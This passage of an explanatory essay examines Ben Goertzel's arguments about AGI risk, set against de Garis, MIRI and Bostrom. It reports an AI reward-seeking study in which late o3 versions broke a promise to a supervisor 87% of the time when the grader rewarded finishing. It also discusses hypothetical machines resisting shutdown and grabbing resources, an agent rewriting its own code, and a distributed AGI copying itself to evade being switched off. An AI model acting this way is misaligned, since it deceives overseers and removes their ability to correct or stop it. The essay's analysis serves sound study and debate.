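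The 2025 conversation with de Garis also raised the question of what signs would reveal the singularity. Speaking to Info-Tech Research Group, Goertzel mentioned AI tools that speed up AI development, a possible early sign. One morning before breakfast, he had used them to write about ten programs to test an algorithm, each of which would once have taken him half a day. He estimated the speed-up at 20 to 50 times and said this is what one would expect in the "endgame period before a singularity".

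His figure covers only writing prototypes. If that is a fifth of the work in a research project, making it 50 times faster shortens the whole project by about 20%. A more convincing sign would be entire projects finishing many times faster, including choosing the problem and checking the results.

### The Artilect War

De Garis thinks the transition may kill billions of people before any machine decides to harm them. In *The Artilect War* he predicts that humanity will divide into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans, who consider them too dangerous to build. The Terrans can win only while the machines are weak enough to stop, which gives them a reason to strike early. The Cosmists know this, so they have a reason to arm themselves.

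The stakes in this story are high because de Garis puts the limits of intelligence far above the human level. Goertzel told Shapira that, according to de Garis, a grain of sand could hold a quadrillion times the intelligence of the human species if computers used components far smaller than atoms. In its announcement of the 2026 debate, Lifeboat Foundation asks whether humanity will become a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Goertzel agrees that human intelligence is nowhere near the physical maximum, so the two men disagree mainly about how people will react.

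In the Future Day discussions, Goertzel replied to the war scenario that the early benefits of AGI may soften the opposition. A person whose mother has recovered from Alzheimer's disease thanks to an AGI may be less inclined to bomb the data centre. This is plausible, but a committed Terran could accept the cure and still oppose building the next, more powerful machine.

Timing is also a problem for Goertzel. He told Koetsier that language models might make 80 to 95% of human jobs obsolete before AGI exists. Because a company can lay off staff in an afternoon and a new drug needs years of trials, many people may feel the losses long before the benefits.

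Goertzel told Koetsier that he is very optimistic about life after the singularity but more worried about the path there, especially for poorer countries. He thinks governments handled the pandemic badly and that AGI is a much bigger problem. He also told Shapira that AI below human level could kill everyone if somebody connected faulty code to the most powerful weapons.

De Garis imagines a war over whether to build artilects at all, whereas in Goertzel's arms race both governments want to build them and each is afraid of coming second. An arms race doesn't require a mass movement of Terrans and could begin before most people had formed an opinion. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about dates, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is going to be necessary.

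### Joining the machines

The 2026 announcement also includes the question, "If we can't beat them, do we join them?" Mind uploading would be the most complete way to join them. Dvorsky, whose objections Goertzel answered in the 2013 interview with Ford, was not hostile to uploading. In io9's *You Might Never Upload Your Brain Into a Computer*, he dismissed the usual complaints about slow computers and missing bodies before raising the objections he considered serious.

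The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis raises the first objection, that no computer can reproduce a brain because consciousness arises from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. He compares consciousness to the stock market. But an unpredictable system can still be simulated. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Melbourne on a given afternoon next year, yet it produces realistic weather. Likewise, an upload would have to think like the original person, but not predict that person's every thought.

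Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show that uploading seems feasible under the known laws of physics. He thinks only a small minority of researchers believe the brain depends on quantum computing, but he told Shapira that whether a digital computer can be conscious is worth arguing about.

Dvorsky's objections about consciousness are harder to answer. The philosopher David Pearce told him that someone who hears the moves of a chess game can replay it perfectly without learning anything about the texture of the pieces. An upload might similarly reproduce everything a person says and does while having different experiences, or none. Asking the upload wouldn't reveal which, since it would give the same answers either way.

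Even a conscious upload might be only a copy, and the original person would still die. Goertzel seems untroubled by copying. He told Koetsier that one version of a person could live out an ideal human life while another explored virtual worlds and multiplied its intelligence a hundredfold. The second might eventually put its human memories into cold storage, much as adults forget what they did each day at preschool. Copying fits his view of the mind as a set of patterns, because a pattern can exist in two places. The idea is less comforting to someone who wants to avoid dying, not just to be survived by a copy.

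The blog Integral Options argued in a May 2013 reply to the interview that Dvorsky had missed the most important objection, which is that a mind is "embodied and relational", so a brain scan leaves much of it out. Dvorsky had already suggested giving uploads simulated bodies in a simulated world, and Goertzel himself thinks human-like intelligence needs a body. Relationships are harder to preserve, because a widow who uploaded alone would lose not only her neighbourhood but also her friends and children, unless they uploaded too or could visit her.

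The practical obstacles are also large. Goertzel told Rutt that nobody can scan the mind out of a living brain, or freeze a dead one, slice it, scan it and work out how it behaved when it was alive. A scan of a dead brain is like a single photograph of a billiards game, which shows where the balls are but not how they are moving. Cryonics, the subject of one of Ford's 2011 interviews, would leave future scientists with the same problem.

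Goertzel thought mind uploading was much further off than AGI built as software. If he is right, people will have to decide whether to build godlike machines before they can join them by uploading their own minds.

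## Why Goertzel rejects MIRI's case for catastrophe

De Garis expects people to fight a war over artilects. Researchers at MIRI expect a catastrophe even without one, because they think a superintelligent machine would probably wipe out humanity while pursuing its own goals. Goertzel has argued with them since 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led MIRI's founding, visited Goertzel's company Webmind and urged its staff to consider stopping their work. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025) that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was developing to create AGI.

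Goertzel named MIRI's central claim the "Scary Idea" in a blog post of October 2010, which IEET also carried. The claim is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He wrote the post after commenters on his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. He couldn't find the whole argument set out anywhere, so he reconstructed it from conversations and online writing as four premises:

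1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to end up with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably safe design, it is highly likely to produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

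Goertzel agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, and that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He finds the first premise fairly plausible but doubts the other three.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, debated the post with him in writing between January and May 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with their points of agreement, including that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology could prevent it. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

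### The four premises

Goertzel mainly objects that the first premise is irrelevant, because nobody plans to build a random mind. He told Shapira that a random child wouldn't love him either, but that his own children aren't random because he raised them in a specific way.

The best reply is that engineers control only part of what they build. One reader of the 2010 post pointed out that software nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has tested, and that an AGI's concern for human life could be one of those parts. This reply assumes only that people will try to build a safe mind and fail, not that the mind will be random.

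On the second premise, Goertzel thinks human values are fairly robust, because they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms. But all those changes happened in human brains, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to human values in a machine. Another reader said the bigger problem was putting the values into the machine correctly in the first place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine with the goal "make us smile", which paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles.

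Goertzel agrees that nobody can write human values down precisely, so he concludes that an AGI should absorb them by living and working with people. Language models have made this more plausible, since they learn a lot about what people mean by "make us smile". But a machine could know what people value without caring about it, as Ford points out in his essay on moral motivation.

Goertzel's objection to the third premise has weakened. In 2010 he considered a hard takeoff possible but couldn't estimate the odds, and he expected gradual progress towards any AGI capable of one. He thought researchers would study the ethics of early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and humanity would then decide together whether to go further. He now expects a significantly superhuman machine within a year of the first AGI. That is still slower than the takeoff of minutes, hours or days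 that Bostrom describes, but it leaves humanity very little time to make that decision.

The fourth premise is that only a proof of safety gives good protection. Goertzel doubts that a useful proof is possible. It would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody has. He also thinks any intelligent system with realistic computing power will be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design might allow a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to be built. He has kept up this objection, publishing a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept" in May 2024.

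But the difficulty of proving a machine safe isn't evidence that it is safe, and could equally be a reason not to build it. There are also many options between a complete proof and hoping for the best, and Goertzel has been working on some of them. He told Shapira that he had found designs whose goals should remain stable as they modify themselves, provided they are already intelligent enough to predict the effects of each change. He couldn't prove the same for a machine of barely human intelligence, so his mathematics helps least in the period he thinks is most dangerous, just after the first AGI.

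### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom says only that such combinations are possible "in principle".

Goertzel has little interest in what is possible in principle. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he remarks that thermodynamics also allows a person's head to turn into a three-headed robotic chicken. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, he instead proposes an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and goals strongly influence each other in practice.

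Goertzel draws part of his evidence from animals. He argues that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But evolution may have produced both traits in animals that care for their young and live in groups, and a machine would have a different history. There are also intelligent psychopaths. One reader of the 2010 post asked how much empathy people have for *E. coli* bacteria, which challenges his argument if a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above bacteria.

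Shapira got Goertzel to separate three claims:

- At least one possible mind combines great intelligence with terrible goals.
- Such minds make up a large share of all possible minds.
- People will actually build one.

Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest", but he accepted that the first claim is probably true. He was unsure about the second and said the third is the one to care about.

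MIRI can use the first claim to answer anyone who says that a superintelligence is bound to be kind, but the Scary Idea depends on the third claim being probable. By Goertzel's account, MIRI's people tended to switch between the two. In 2010 Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, told a class Goertzel was teaching that a superhuman AGI would be almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she cited random minds. When he objected, she said there was at least some risk and it was better to be safe than sorry.

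He found this retreat intellectually dishonest. But her second position is a better argument for caution than he allows. Building AGI might still be a terrible gamble even if the chance of extinction is 10%, which would make the Scary Idea false.

Goertzel can reject the Scary Idea by showing only that MIRI hasn't established a high probability of catastrophe, but to justify building AGI quickly he has to show that the risk is worth taking. He refuses to estimate that risk. When Shapira pressed him for a number, he jokingly offered π percent, because pi is "a very nice number". Even that is about one chance in 32, a higher risk of death than most people would accept to board an aeroplane.

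He does argue for accepting some risk. He expects people to keep developing more dangerous weapons if AGI isn't built, and he thinks AGI could protect humanity from them. Delay also means more deaths from diseases that an AGI might cure. In 2010 he said that those who avoid building beneficial AGI are "killing my grandma". These harms are real, but weighing them against the risk of building AGI requires probabilities that he says nobody can estimate.

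Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping somebody else's project takes a much stronger argument. This is true of most software, but makers of new drugs and nuclear reactors have to provide evidence of safety first, because other people would suffer if they were wrong.

### A machine devoted to pi

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi. He thought such a machine would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. A programmer can specify the digits of pi in a few lines of code, but nobody can do that for human welfare.

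The machine would be dangerous because calculating more digits would require more computers, and therefore more electricity and materials, and because anyone able to switch it off could stop the calculation. Bostrom argues that many final goals would lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

Goertzel replied that calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence, so a superintelligence built for that purpose would probably end up with a less idiotic goal. He had suggested how this might happen while discussing a similar machine that turns every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He said that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so a real mind would rely partly on other processes, and as these interacted with the world they could pull it away from its original goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument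 for this.

Muehlhauser couldn't see why the machine would change its goal. If it judges every option by the number of digits it will produce, stopping work on pi is one of the worst options. A reader of the dialogue added that plenty of intelligent people already devote themselves to pi, inventing algorithms, searching for patterns in the digits and building supercomputers to calculate more.

Even if Goertzel is right that the machine's goal would drift, the new goal might not be good for people. A machine that stopped calculating digits of pi might start searching for prime numbers instead, and need just as much electricity.

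A machine devoted to computing pi is possible but unlikely, because nobody would pay for it. Another reader thought that a universe full of money or extraordinary stock prices was a more realistic danger. MIRI's case is much stronger with a goal like that, because a company might choose it and a machine might pursue it far beyond what the company wanted. Goertzel worries about this too. He told Shapira that the makers of the first AGI might be thinking about their own wealth and power instead of the good of humanity.

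### Minds that revise their own goals

Goertzel's deeper objection is that MIRI has the wrong picture of a mind. In one of the two pictures he contrasts, a goal-maximizing superintelligence has one fixed goal, chooses whatever actions best achieve it, and protects it from change, as in the pi example.

An open-ended intelligence, as the philosopher Weinbaum and his colleague Viktoras Veitas describe it, keeps revising its goals as it develops. Its drive to preserve itself as a distinct system conflicts with its drive to grow into something new. Goertzel compares it to a child, who develops new interests as well as getting better at pursuing existing ones. A boy who loves dinosaurs at six may care only about music at 16.

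Goertzel returned to the subject in 2022 at Ford's online conference, Stepping Into the Future. The Lifeboat Foundation posted the video that June under the title "Open Ended vs Closed Minded Conceptions of Superintelligence".

An open-ended mind might be safer in one way, because it is less likely to pursue a single bad goal, such as calculating pi, forever. But it could also outgrow compassion. In 2015 Goertzel largely accepted that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably abandon them if it could modify itself freely. He doubted only that this would lead to human extinction. He suggested that the machines might go elsewhere and leave people alone, but said that humans could no more predict this than ants could predict what human settlers would do to their colonies.

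By 2026 he was more hopeful about the goals themselves. He told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate if it started that way. He compared compassion to an attractor, a state a system tends to return to, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. He hadn't managed to convince himself that an AGI with bad values would become compassionate.

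The two views are hard to reconcile. If compassion survives every revision, it works much like the fixed goals Goertzel says a superintelligence won't have. Otherwise, we have no particular reason to expect the machine to stay friendly. He could say that compassion is unusually stable while other goals change, but then compassion, rather than open-endedness, would be what makes the machine safe.

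In one of his arguments against Bostrom, Goertzel says that the winners of a struggle between AGIs would probably be those that didn't care about preserving themselves or their goals and simply built the most powerful successors they could. This is a decent argument against the idea that every superintelligence will protect its goals, but a world dominated by such machines doesn't sound any safer for humans. Goertzel answers that he doesn't expect a simple struggle of this kind.

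### Do the dangers belong to reward maximizers?

Goertzel argues that many of the problems Bostrom describes come from building machines to maximize rewards, and don't apply to AI in general. He is referring to reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a system's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined what this training does to a real model. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers had to distinguish a model that follows its developers' intentions from one that merely tries to please the grader, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

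They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
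|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless choices such as quotation mark style.

These results support Goertzel's suspicion of reward-based training. They don't show that the danger is limited to it, because the researchers didn't test a system that learned in another way. The o3 model also isn't much like the pi machine. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between situations, not as a single goal that explains everything a model does.

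Goertzel also deserves some credit for the method. In 2015 he proposed experiments on less intelligent AIs to find out when a seemingly cooperative system might turn against its makers. This study is close to what he proposed, though its results aren't very reassuring.

They also narrow his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes the book's central claim, which covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Goertzel accuses them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but a commenter on his post pointed out that they make an exception for different techniques. Goertzel also thinks current techniques are the wrong basis for a beneficial AGI. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly in believing that he has a better alternative and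 that it can arrive in time, though his own agent still relies on an ordinary language model.

### Bringing up an AGI

Goertzel would instead make compassion one of an AGI's main goals from the beginning and then raise the AGI well. He told Shapira that it should be able to examine itself and understand others, and should mature by working with people on beneficial projects. He wants early AGIs to work in education, healthcare and science rather than advertising or war. He has five children and said that raising the three who are now adults to be warm and compassionate was "not that hard".

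Shapira objected that children are born with much of their capacity for compassion. A reader of the 2010 post similarly argued that a tiger may attack a devoted keeper because it is hungry. Goertzel agrees that good parenting isn't enough and that the capacity for compassion has to be part of the design. His children got that capacity from evolution, but he has to build it into an AGI.

The o3 experiment raises a further difficulty. A child who shares his toys when his mother is watching may have learned to be generous, or he may have learned what pleases her. Someone raising an AGI couldn't tell which lesson it had learned from its good behaviour during its upbringing alone, whether the feedback came from an automated grader or a kind teacher.

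Goertzel's experiments are at an early stage. The OmegaClaw agent sometimes misunderstands what people want, and it has occasionally disabled itself by rewriting its own code. It now tests changes on a copy of itself first. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, his team hadn't yet added the compassionate goal system, so the most important part of the proposal was untested.

### Giving nobody control

The other half of the proposal is to stop any single company or government from controlling AGI. SingularityNET is meant to run AGI on computers around the world, with no central owner. Goertzel argues that if thousands or millions of people help develop and govern an AGI, it is less likely to serve one group's narrow aims. He adds that open-source software is often safer than secret software, because many people can inspect it.

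Goertzel particularly dislikes Bostrom's suggestion that governments might let a small, isolated team develop superintelligence. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer he quotes, calls this "the highway to tyranny" and asks who would control the few people in charge, a question that MIRI's fear of extinction doesn't resolve.

But a network that no government can seize is also hard to switch off. The operator of a single data centre can cut the power to a dangerous AGI, but if the AGI runs on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, all their owners have to agree to stop it, and it may be able to copy itself faster than they can reach agreement. Open code is also a problem because anyone can modify a compassionate AGI to remove its compassion. Goertzel acknowledges that terrorists or dictators could misuse the code, but expects them to make slower progress than the worldwide community of developers.

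Goertzel predicts that decentralized superintelligences would eventually form a "mindplex", which would be more unified than a society but less unified than a single mind. They could share thoughts directly, and he thinks they would cooperate because cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. Even if they cooperated with one another, they might not cooperate with people. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects them to care about humans if their makers design them properly, so people's safety would depend on the same untested compassion as the rest of his argument.

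He also has money at stake. SingularityNET's cryptocurrency merged with two others in 2024, and Shapira put the market value of the combined token, ASI, at $541 million. Goertzel's organisation pays developers from a reserve of tokens, and he plans to convert customers' subscription payments into tokens behind the scenes, which would increase demand for them. His case for decentralization may still be right, and he was already arguing for open-source AGI before SingularityNET existed. But if governments decided that AGI was safer under central control, his network would be among those to lose out.
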